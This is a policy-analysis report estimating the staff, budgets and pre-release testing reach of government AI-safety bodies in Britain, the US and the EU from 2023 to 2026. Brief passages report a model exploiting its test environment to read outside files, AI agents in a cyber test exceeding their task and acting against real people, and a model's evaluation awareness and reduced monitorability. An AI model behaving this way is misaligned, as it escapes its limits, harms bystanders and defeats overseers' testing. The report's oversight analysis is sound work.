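| Evaluators per area at each developer | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| All evaluators | 27 | 120 | 480 |
| Embedded staff (per developer) | 6 (2) | 30 (5) | 150 (15) |
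| Support staff | 6 | 150 | 1,134 |
| Total staff | 39 | 300 | 1,764 |
| Cost per year | $18 million | $136 million | $801 million |

The high result is 45 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of about eleven. Moderate disagreements about the inputs multiply, so two well-informed officials could reach staffing estimates that differ tenfold without either making an obvious mistake.

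The 39 staff in the low case could find some dangers in the leading American models, much as UK AISI does now, but they could hardly defend an order to stop a training run if the company contested it. The middle case is the more sensible basis for planning a regime like Amodei's. Nuclear staffing gives a similar figure, since 52 people for each of six developers makes 312, but this is weak support at best because the nuclear comparison fits so badly. The high case is close to IFP's $850 million by coincidence, since the two calculations have almost nothing in common.

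Several things could raise the middle case. If computing cost as much as staff and overheads together, instead of 8 percent as much, the total cost would rise from $136 million to about $243 million. Chinese open-weight models would also need testing, though without embedded staff. If AI began to automate AI research, developers might produce new models much more often. Tripling the testing work for each risk area would raise the middle case from 300 people to 780, possibly when a government has the least time to hire.

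The multiplication also overstates some of the work required. A biology test built for one developer's model will mostly work on another's, so a tenth developer adds less work than the third did. This matters most in the high case, where the 480 evaluators would duplicate much of each other's work.

### Whether a government could manage with fewer people

Some people doubt that oversight needs a large state staff. A government could rely on liability, letting victims sue developers in existing courts for the harm their models cause. Developers and their insurers, who know the models better than officials do, would then have a reason to find the dangers themselves.

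Liability is poorly suited to preventing the worst outcomes. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when the possible damage exceeds that amount, and courts act only after the harm. Amodei argues that regulation should add to existing liability rather than replace it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and considers liability vital but insufficient alone because the incentives are misaligned.

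Another approach is to make society harder to hurt, for instance by patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*. Unlike testing, it helps against models that no tester has seen, including stolen or foreign ones. The state must still do much of the work, though in health and cybersecurity agencies. Officials also need some idea of what models can do to decide which defences to build first. Resilience offers less protection against a system that has escaped its developer's control and can adapt to each new defence.

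Private auditors are the most serious alternative, and American legislation may well rely on them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft in which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each developer periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found a type of imminent risk listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

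Even this design needs capable officials. When a report arrives, somebody at the Commerce Department has to judge quickly whether the evidence meets a demanding legal threshold, and the developer will probably argue that it doesn't. Somebody also has to check the auditors, because they will want the developer's business next year. Financial auditing had the same problem. Enron's auditor had also earned large consulting fees from the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect audit firms, and by 2024 the board's budget was about $385 million. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop the EU AI Office has already held on how qualified and how independent outside evaluators must be.

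Suppose that, in the middle case, auditors do all the work of the 120 evaluators and the government repeats one test in five, which takes 24 people. Another ten license and inspect the auditors, and the 30 embedded staff stay. With an equal number of support staff, the government's total falls from 300 people to 128, who would cost about $58 million a year. If the auditors supply the embedded staff too, it falls to 68 people and about $31 million, still more than IFP's limited centre. These savings assume that enough good auditors exist, and Christoph describes the supply of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the EU's own small unit.

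## Counting staff and budgets from 2023 to 2026

Government AI testing bodies grew very fast from almost nothing in 2023 and 2024, but their growth has since diverged. Britain's institute has roughly trebled its technical staff since spring 2024 and is due a large budget increase. The American centre has received about $10 million a year from Congress since it started. The EU AI Office has only recently reached the size the European Commission announced for it in 2024. These trends are fairly clear, but the growth rates are much less certain because published figures that look alike often measure different things.

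### Staff

Ian Hogarth, who took charge of the British taskforce that became UK AISI, recalled that the technology department had one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. In May 2024, the government put the institute's technical staff at more than 30 when it announced plans for a San Francisco office. In August 2025, Transformer counted about 90 technical staff out of a total of about 250. The institute's own latest figure for technical staff is more than 100.

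The technical and total staff counts are easy to confuse. Technical staff tripled in the 15 months from May 2024 to August 2025, which is about 140 percent a year. Comparing the 30 technical staff of May 2024 with the total of 250 in August 2025 instead gives eightfold growth, or about 445 percent a year. The New York Times was probably counting only technical staff when it reported in May 2026 that the institute had "roughly 100 employees". Read as a total, that figure would mean the institute had lost 150 people in nine months.

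Hiring has probably slowed, but it is unclear by how much. Growth from 90 technical staff to just over 100 in about nine months would be little more than 11 percent, a large slowdown. But "more than 100" is a minimum, and an organisation can leave such a phrase on its website long after the number has grown.

The EU's figures for its AI Office include both planned staff and staff in post. On 29 May 2024 the European Commission announced that the Office would employ more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In 2025 the Commission reported more than 125 people in post. In mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140. Agence Europe quotes her as saying that most of the 40 or so staff in the safety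 unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

Counting only people in post, the Office grew by about 12 percent between 2025 and mid-2026. Treating the 2024 plan as a headcount would wrongly suggest that it shrank by about a tenth and then recovered, or that it didn't grow at all in two years. Some of the 12 percent growth may not be real, because the Commission's website still had the figure of 125 after 7 May 2026, within weeks or months of Virkkunen's answer. The Office also didn't start from zero, since the Commission formed it largely out of a directorate that already worked on AI. It is still recruiting through an open application form, but the number of people who have joined since mid-2026 is unknown.

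The most serious gap in the staffing figures is the American centre's headcount. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the centre "tiny" and mentions departures, but gives no number. The centre's budget allows a rough estimate. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Trump administration asked for another $16.053 million for the centre. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing with the president's science adviser, links the increase to 34 new posts. That comes to about $472,000 per post, including any associated computing and contracts. At the same cost per person, the $10 million to $15 million the centre had in fiscal 2026 would pay for 21 to 32 people.

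This estimate could easily be wrong by ten people in either direction. The 34 posts are for AI work across a wider NIST programme, so some may not go to the centre. Staff on loan from other agencies would raise the number without costing the centre anything, and unfilled vacancies would lower it. Still, the centre seems very unlikely to have had more than about 50 people on that budget, which would be a fifth of the British total.

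The six smaller institutes are harder to count, partly because several are networks or parts of other bodies. Japan's institute sits inside a government information technology agency and draws on people from many ministries. India's institute works through universities and research institutes, so a single headcount would mean little. South Korea launched its institute inside a state electronics laboratory in November 2024 and planned for about 30 staff. Singapore designated an existing university research centre as its institute. Canada's institute started in November 2024 and Australia's in 2026.

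| Body | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, technical staff | 1 (June, whole department) | 30+ (May) | about 90 (August) | 100+ | Hogarth; British government; Transformer; AI Security Institute |
| UK AISI, all staff | unknown | unknown | about 250 (August) | unknown | Transformer |
| American centre, all staff | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown; 21 to 32 on the estimate above | Calculated from House Science Committee |
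| EU AI Office, all staff | not yet founded | 140+ (plan) | 125+ | 140+ (mid-year) | Law Society Gazette; European Commission; Agence Europe |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | not yet founded | unknown | unknown | 40+ (mid-year) | Agence Europe |
| South Korea, all staff | not yet founded | about 30 (plan) | unknown | unknown | South Korean government |
| Japan, Singapore, Canada, India, Australia | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | |

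### British money

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million in start-up money for the taskforce that preceded UK AISI. The institute now receives £66 million a year. Because the £100 million was not a budget for one year, the difference between the two figures does not show that the government cut funding by a third.

The New York Times gives a third number, £360 million of government money, alongside the roughly $10 million that the American centre would receive "this year". This makes the British institute look 48 times as well funded, but the £360 million must cover several years. It may be the original £100 million plus four years at £66 million, which would make £364 million, though the newspaper doesn't explain it.

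The gap is much smaller when annual funding is compared. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, and at that rate £66 million is about $89 million. So Britain spends about nine times as much a year as Congress gives the American centre. ABC News gives a ratio of about eight to one. If money that the centre borrowed is included, the ratio in fiscal 2026 was closer to six to one.

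Some of the British money goes to outside researchers through grants, which the institute puts at more than £15 million. If all of that came out of one year's budget, £51 million would remain for the institute's own staff and testing. The yearly reduction is probably smaller, because grants usually run for several years and the institute writes of "mobilising" the money, which may include contributions from partners. Grants can fund useful research, but a university team with a grant can't test a confidential model the week before its release.

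The institute has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. Adding their full value to its budget would make the institute look more than 20 times richer than it is, but leaving them out would understate what its testers can do.

On 24 October 2026, four days before the budget, the government announced another £120 million for the institute. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money is for testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. The Treasury gives no period in the line that promises the money, but it describes another item in the same package, on AI's effects on jobs, as "£10 million per year", which suggests that the £120 million isn't an annual sum.

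The growth rate depends heavily on the period over which the new money arrives. The table assumes that this money comes on top of £66 million a year and arrives in equal instalments.

| If the £120 million covers | Added each year | New annual budget | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £186 million | 182% |
| Two years | £60 million | £126 million | 91% |
| Three years | £40 million | £106 million | 61% |
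| Five years | £24 million | £90 million | 36% |

The £120 million seems most likely to cover two or three years, since departments' day-to-day budgets already run to March 2029. That would raise the institute's annual budget by between 61 and 91 percent, a big increase for any public body. Mistaking the £120 million for an annual sum would suggest that the budget had nearly trebled. The word "additional" is also ambiguous. It could mean additional to the institute's current budget or to what the Treasury had planned for it in those years, and the two may differ.

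The institute receives only part of the security package. The Treasury also announced £165 million for biosecurity (including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats), £60 million for cyber defence, and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The total, including the institute's share, is £415 million. Nearly three-quarters of it pays for defences against attack rather than for understanding or constraining frontier models. A series on oversight should exclude that spending, although it may well save more lives per pound than testing does. The series should also exclude the £200 million in model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity laboratory, because credits can't be used to pay staff.

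### American money

Congress first funded the American centre in the spending law for fiscal 2024, with up to $10 million, and used the same wording in the law for fiscal 2026. Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending, quotes the explanatory statement as setting aside "up to $10,000,000" for the centre and "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research as a whole. Because the centre's figure was a maximum, NIST could have given it less while maintaining the wider research. In an April 2026 letter asking Congress for more money, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories described $10 million as allocated to the centre, without mentioning that this was a maximum.

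The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies. IFP spreads the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which brings its estimate of the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million. The loan predates the Trump administration's plans for the centre and was meant for evaluation tools and testing models and safeguards. It can pay for testers, but it doesn't renew automatically, and the centre may have to repay some of it. In June 2026 Zoe Lofgren offered an amendment on reimbursing loans and then withdrew it, according to the House Science Committee.

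For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $27 million for the centre. About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating AI systems developed in the United States and abroad, and $5 million to research and published evaluations of frontier models. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives a slightly different total, showing the centre's budget rising from $11 million to $28 million. The extra million is probably the $0.947 million of routine adjustments that the House Science Committee's briefing lists separately from the expansion.

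How much growth the request represents depends on the starting point:

- From the $10 million that Congress appropriated, $27 million is an increase of 170 percent.
- From the $11 million in NIST's budget documents, it is 145 percent.
- From the $15 million that the centre could spend once the loan is included, it is 80 percent.

The last of these is the best measure of capacity, because it compares what the centre could spend in one year with what it could spend in the next. The $27 million is part of a $73 million request for AI work at NIST, which is itself part of a $173 million request for AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together. The administration wanted the centre to grow while NIST as a whole shrank. It asked for $854 million for the agency, down 28 percent from $1,184 million in fiscal 2026, not counting projects that individual members of Congress had added to the 2026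 budget.

### What Congress has done with the request

By mid-November 2026 Congress had not enacted the $27 million. On 13 May the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 to advance the bill that funds the Commerce Department, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). By late July the full House had passed three of its twelve spending bills, by the National Taxpayers Union's count, but not that one. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft, prepared for its own session.

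According to Gates and Szakal, the House bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested and $118.5 million less than in fiscal 2026. So even if the House gives the centre everything the president requested, the other NIST scientists it would naturally turn to for help will lose funding.

The previous year's law was late too. The House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026) reports that President Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, nearly four months after fiscal 2026 began. The committee later announced that the House had sent the president a bill to avert a shutdown in October 2026. If that bill was an ordinary stopgap, it keeps the centre's funding at last year's $10 million, and the loan that supplemented this amount was for fiscal 2025 and 2026. The centre may therefore have started fiscal 2027 with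 a third less to spend than the year before, although its published request pointed to a sharp rise.

NIST could prevent this without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that about 70 percent of the agency's main science account is flexible, and that the Commerce Department has another fund for one-off needs, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could also buy evaluations from the centre or lend it staff. This support might not appear in the centre's budget line, so the appropriation is also an imperfect measure of the centre's capacity.

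A separate bill, Obernolte's H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later. Authorisation only permits spending, so the bill could become law and the centre still receive nothing extra unless a separate spending law provides the money. The $20 million is also less than the administration requested for the first year. For both reasons, it would be wrong to count it as an increase on top of the $27 million.

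The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) could at least improve the figures. It would require the commerce secretary to report the centre's budget to Congress every year, along with any staff shortages that affected its work.

In the table below, US fiscal years are named for the year in which they end, and British financial years run from April to March. The EU AI Office pays for its staff and programmes from wider Commission budgets, and no comparable annual figure is available for the Office alone.

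| Body | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £100 million to start up | unknown | £66 million | £66 million | £66 million plus part of £120 million | British government; AI Security Institute; HM Treasury |
| American centre, from Congress | none | up to $10 million | about $10 million | up to $10 million | $27 million requested | ABC News; Federal Budget IQ; House Science Committee |
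| American centre, loan | none | none | about $5 million | about $5 million | unknown | IFP, divided evenly |
| EU AI Office | not yet founded | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | |
| Canada | none | C$50 million over five years | included in 2024 | included in 2024 | included in 2024 | Canadian government |
| Australia | none | none | A$29.9 million announced | unknown | unknown | Australian government |
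| Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | |

Canada's C$50 million comes to C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million. The headline total can mislead because it looks several times larger than the American centre's budget. Canada's funding is still generous per head, since the United States has more than eight times as many people.

### How the growth compares with the industry's

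Growth rates from the first year or two are nearly useless for planning. UK AISI and its predecessor went from one specialist to more than 30 in under a year, a rate no organisation could repeat from a base of 100. Later figures are more informative, though a global average would hide the differences between countries. Britain kept hiring technical staff and now has room for another round of hiring. The EU spent two years filling posts it had already announced, partly because specialists were hard to recruit. The United States, where nearly all the leading developers are, kept its centre's regular funding flat while political support wavered.

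Even the British growth looks modest beside that of the companies Britain tests. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic might soon be worth $900 billion, which would be 225 times its value of about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023. A valuation indicates how much money a developer can raise to hire researchers that governments also want, or to buy more computing power. It can't show how many more testers a government needs, because it reflects what investors expect rather than what the company spends.

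Spending is a better comparison. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing power for research and training, excluding researchers' pay. That was about 56 times UK AISI's present annual budget and 500 times the American centre's appropriation. If the Treasury paid out the whole £120 million in one year, it would raise the British institute's budget to about $250 million, a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on that computing in 2024.

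These ratios overstate the disadvantage, because testing a model costs far less than creating one. A fairer measure would compare government testers with developers' safety staff, but the companies don't publish counts that use a common definition. As a crude indication of scale, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, more than eleven for every technical employee in UK AISI's published count.

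## Measuring what share of frontier models governments test before release

Staff and budgets are inputs to government oversight. One measure of its output is testing reach, the share of frontier releases that a government body tests, together with how deep and how early the tests are. People can reasonably disagree about which releases count as frontier and which count as tested, so defensible estimates of the share for 2025 alone range from 33 to 100 percent.

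### What goes into the fraction

Measuring this share requires counting frontier releases, but "frontier" has no fixed meaning. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines frontier models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, so the threshold rises whenever a better model appears. The think tank says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clearly in the lead, and that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also developing frontier models.

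Defining frontier models by capability would be less arbitrary than listing companies, but someone would still have to choose the cut-off. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both would be included if the cut-off were eight months behind the leading models, but not if it were three.

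The share also depends on which releases count as new models. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, but they are one model with different safeguards. The next month it released Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer's report on its tests of the model, describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, so a count of only capability advances would leave it out. Suppose a government tests a developer's two major releases in a year but none of its four minor updates. Its share is 100 percent if only major releases count and 33 percent if the updates count too.

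The numerator depends on what counts as a government test. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it wrote that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the US government. Officials may have tested the models themselves or only seen OpenAI's results, and only the first should count. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that "a partner" saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. The unnamed partner could be a government body or a private company. China's state review of public AI services is also hard to classify, since it judges whether to approve a service and may involve little testing of dangerous capabilities.

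"Before release" also needs a definition. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview before public release, since Anthropic gave the model only to a limited set of partners. But the published dates don't show whether the test came before the first partner used the model.

### A count of 18 flagships

The table covers one prominent flagship model a year from each of six developers. Its last column stops at the end of June 2026 because the US government has been much more secretive about its testing since then. "Before" means that the developer or a government body has said publicly that a government tested the model, or received it for evaluation, before the public could use it. "After" means that the first known government test came after the public could use the model. "Not stated" means only that the public statements behind the count don't establish that a government tested the model. The count excludes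 China's own reviews.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1: before (US, UK) | GPT-5: before (US, UK) | GPT-5.5: before (UK) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version: before (US, UK) | Claude Opus 4.5: before (UK) | Mythos Preview: before (UK) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro: not stated | Gemini 3 Pro: before (UK) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: not stated |
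| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B: after (US, UK, Singapore) | Llama 4 Maverick: not stated | Muse Spark: not stated |
| DeepSeek | V3: not stated | R1: after (US) | V4-Pro: after (UK) |
| Z.ai | GLM-4-Plus: not stated | GLM-4.5: not stated | GLM-5.2: after (US, UK) |
| **Strict share** (before only) | 2 of 6, 33% | 3 of 6, 50% | 2 of 6, 33% |
| **Generous share** (before or after) | 3 of 6, 50% | 4 of 6, 67% | 4 of 6, 67% |

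With six models a year, classifying one model differently moves the share by 17 percentage points, so the apparent fall in the strict share in 2026 is weak evidence of a real decline. Google had already given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro, and the institute has since announced a closer research partnership with the company. If the institute also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro before release, the strict share for 2026 is 50 percent, the same as in 2025.

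Growth in the generous share has a firmer basis, because the British and American institutes now test Chinese models more systematically. But the share still depends on which Chinese developers are in the sample. Z.ai is a convenient choice because both institutes tested its GLM-5.2. Alibaba would be an equally reasonable choice, and using it instead would lower the generous share for 2026 from 67 percent to 50 percent if neither institute tested its flagship model from that year.

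Several other choices change the result for 2025:

- Counting only the three leading developers raises the strict share from 50 to 100 percent.
- Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google gave to UK AISI only after its release that March, lowers it to 33 percent.
- Treating China's state review as a test could raise it to 83 percent, if both Chinese models passed through that review before the public could use them.

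A government should probably track both the share for the three leaders and the share for all developers. The first shows whether testers see the most dangerous new capabilities early, and it has been fairly high since late 2024. The second shows how many capable models are released without any government testing them first, and the record there is poor. None of the six Chinese models in the table had a known British or American test before release.

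It also matters which government tests a model, because one government's test helps another only if the first shares the results. Most of the recent "before" codes are based on British tests, but only the American government has so far used its powers to hold back a release by one of these companies.

### How access widened

UK AISI tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. That August, the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it its own access to models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The two institutes then ran their first joint pre-release tests, on the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet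 test also covered safeguards.

By March 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, had agreements that gave it access to models before and after release. A slide presentation from NIST (2026) describes a waiver of the companies' terms of service that let testers try to break a model's safeguards. The slides list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA". GSA is the agency that buys services for the rest of the US government. This could mean three agreements with AI developers, or three in total, including those with UK AISI and GSA. At the time, only two companies were publicly known to have agreements.

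On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under new terms, a spokesperson told Axios for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI had renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. The agreements then covered five developers, and Meta and Nvidia were the most obvious companies missing from the announcement. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where military and intelligence specialists can use knowledge that they couldn't put into an ordinary test.

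An agreement allows testing but doesn't guarantee it, so these companies' later models can't all be counted as tested. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. It doesn't give the number of models evaluated or separate tests before release from those after. If CAISI typically ran three evaluations on each model, 40 evaluations would cover only about 13 models.

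UK AISI's trends report of December 2025 gave a total of more than 30 models tested since November 2023. CAISI's total is larger, but it counts evaluations rather than models, so CAISI hasn't necessarily tested more models. Calculating a share from either total would require a matching list of releases.

### The June 2026 order

The voluntary scheme for early government access comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It allows up to 30 days of access, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The access terms set no minimum, so a developer could comply by offering a week.

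The 30 days end when the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, rather than to the public. This could give testers more time. If partners get the model three weeks before the public, a government team that keeps its access has about seven weeks to test before public release.

A classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models are covered. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes the order as telling agencies to assess "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. Under that wording, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might escape review. General-purpose models have tended to improve at biology and hacking together, which makes this gap less serious, but a specialised biology model could still escape review.

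The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The checks would use up some of the 30 days, though these centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts. The delay seems worthwhile for the benchmark itself, which an outside team could review once, but less so for every model.

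Officials showed companies a more detailed framework on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Companies with less advanced systems will probably not be covered. Officials from several offices take part in the review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.

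The White House had no plan to publish any of its AI model evaluation framework, Axios reported. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that reviewed it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports an industry worry that companies outside the meetings may not volunteer for a review they know little about. It was also unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

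Britain, by contrast, lost some access for part of the autumn. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that by 25 September Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model to UK AISI. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5, even though the US government had reviewed that model and Anthropic had restricted it to selected American organisations. Access returned in October, but the share of models Britain tested before release would look much lower for September than for the spring.

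### How deep the tests go

In the share of models tested, an afternoon of prompting counts the same as a month of attacks by experts. The table lists the differences between shallow and deep tests.

| Measure | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Time before release | None, or less than a week | More than 20 working days |
| Version | An early model, or only the public version with its safeguards | The near-final model, both with safeguards and without |
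| Information | The model's answers | Also training data, the developer's own results and the design of its safeguards |
| Risk areas | One | Cyber, biology, chemistry, loss of control and automated AI research |
| Effect | A confidential report | Fixes that testers have checked, or a delayed release |

The time external reviewers get varies across the whole range in the first row. A developer that allowed the full 30 calendar days would give the American testers about 21 working days, at the long end of that range. Few developers have published how many days they gave a government, although competitors would learn almost nothing useful from the number.

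Longer access also takes up more staff time. Anthropic issued four cards between April and September 2026: one for Mythos Preview, one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one for Opus 5, and one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. If each release had a full 30-day review, the government would be reviewing an Anthropic release for 120 of about 180 days. With three developers working at that pace, it would have an average of two releases under review at a time. A small centre might manage this with tests it already has, but it would have little time left to build new ones.

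Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to find out what it can do. A model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure may still be able to explain it, and someone may later find a way around the refusal or steal the model and retrain it. Testers also need the public version to find out how hard its safeguards are to break. NIST reports that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which is good practice, but "frequently" doesn't specify which tests were run without such models.

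Officials have encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. This avoids the common problem of a company training a model further after testers have cleared it. But testing a near-final model leaves less time to fix serious flaws, and the company may have already used earlier versions internally for weeks. Two shorter tests, one during development and one just before release, would probably catch more flaws than one long test at the end.

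Governments test for some risks more than others. CAISI's March slides list national security tests for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and tests of whether outsiders can hijack AI agents. They don't list loss of control or automated AI research as separate areas. UK AISI does more testing in these two areas, and in 2025 it tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for willingness to sabotage AI safety research.

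Governments may temporarily suspend testing even in an established area. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their assigned task and used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed its test designs, and could resume most evaluation work (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A model that reached the institute during the pause could have been counted as tested without undergoing the paused evaluations.

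Testers may also learn less from the same number of days than they used to. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what it can learn from its alignment tests. It also reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6, meaning that it is harder to tell from the model's reasoning what it is doing. Government testers face the same difficulties with less time and less knowledge of how the model was trained.

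The clearest sign of serious testing would be a government changing a model's release, and the American government did this twice in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared it for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress considers these steps a de facto licensing system but doesn't connect either one to a particular test result. The two cases show that officials can restrict a model, but not that officials used test results to decide which models to restrict. In Anthropic's case, the government acted after the models were already public.

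Smaller changes are probably much more common, since both institutes report weaknesses to developers. An institute could publish how many serious weaknesses it reported, how many the developer fixed before launch and how many of those fixes it retested, without describing the weaknesses. Readers could judge the value of testing better from those three numbers than from the share of models tested.

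### Models that the share misses

Western testers usually get open-weight models at the same time as everyone else. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation about eight months later. NIST also describes an assessment of GLM-5.2 after its public release on 16 June 2026. Governments can use such tests to learn what criminals and other states can now do and to help decide which defences to strengthen, but not to fix or stop the release.

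The delay matters more as open models catch up. UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If a government finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model and persuades the developer to restrict it, a comparable open model may arrive within half a year. The restriction therefore mainly gives defenders time to patch their systems.

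The August framework nevertheless excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models. An extension could cover American open models before release, but it would cover Chinese ones only if their developers agreed to submit them.

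The denominator excludes models that developers use only internally, even though the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. CAISI's tests of unreleased models may cover some of these systems. A better denominator would count every model above a set level of capability from the day employees begin using it, but only the developers have a list of those models.

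Incident reports could fill part of this gap. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. These reports come after something has gone wrong, so they can't replace testing before release, but they could alert a government to a system it didn't know about.

Finally, a public count can only include disclosed tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the administration told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews. The new cyber benchmark is also classified. For releases since then, "not stated" is a much weaker sign that no test took place than it was in 2024. The American government may be testing more models than ever while outsiders can verify a smaller share of them.

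The government could publish how many models were covered each year, how many it tested before release, and the median number of days it had access to those it tested. These figures would hardly help an attacker, though the test findings may have to stay secret. Congress could use the figures to check whether a larger budget was producing more or deeper tests.

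## Projecting the trend forward

If capacity and the requirement both keep growing at steady rates, one formula gives the time until they meet:

t = ln(R/C) / (g − r)

A government has capacity C today, in dollars or staff, and needs R in the same unit. If capacity grows at rate g and the requirement at rate r, the two will be equal in t = ln(R/C)/(g − r) years. Here ln(R/C) measures the gap, and g − r is the speed at which it shrinks. If r is at least as large as g, the gap never closes.

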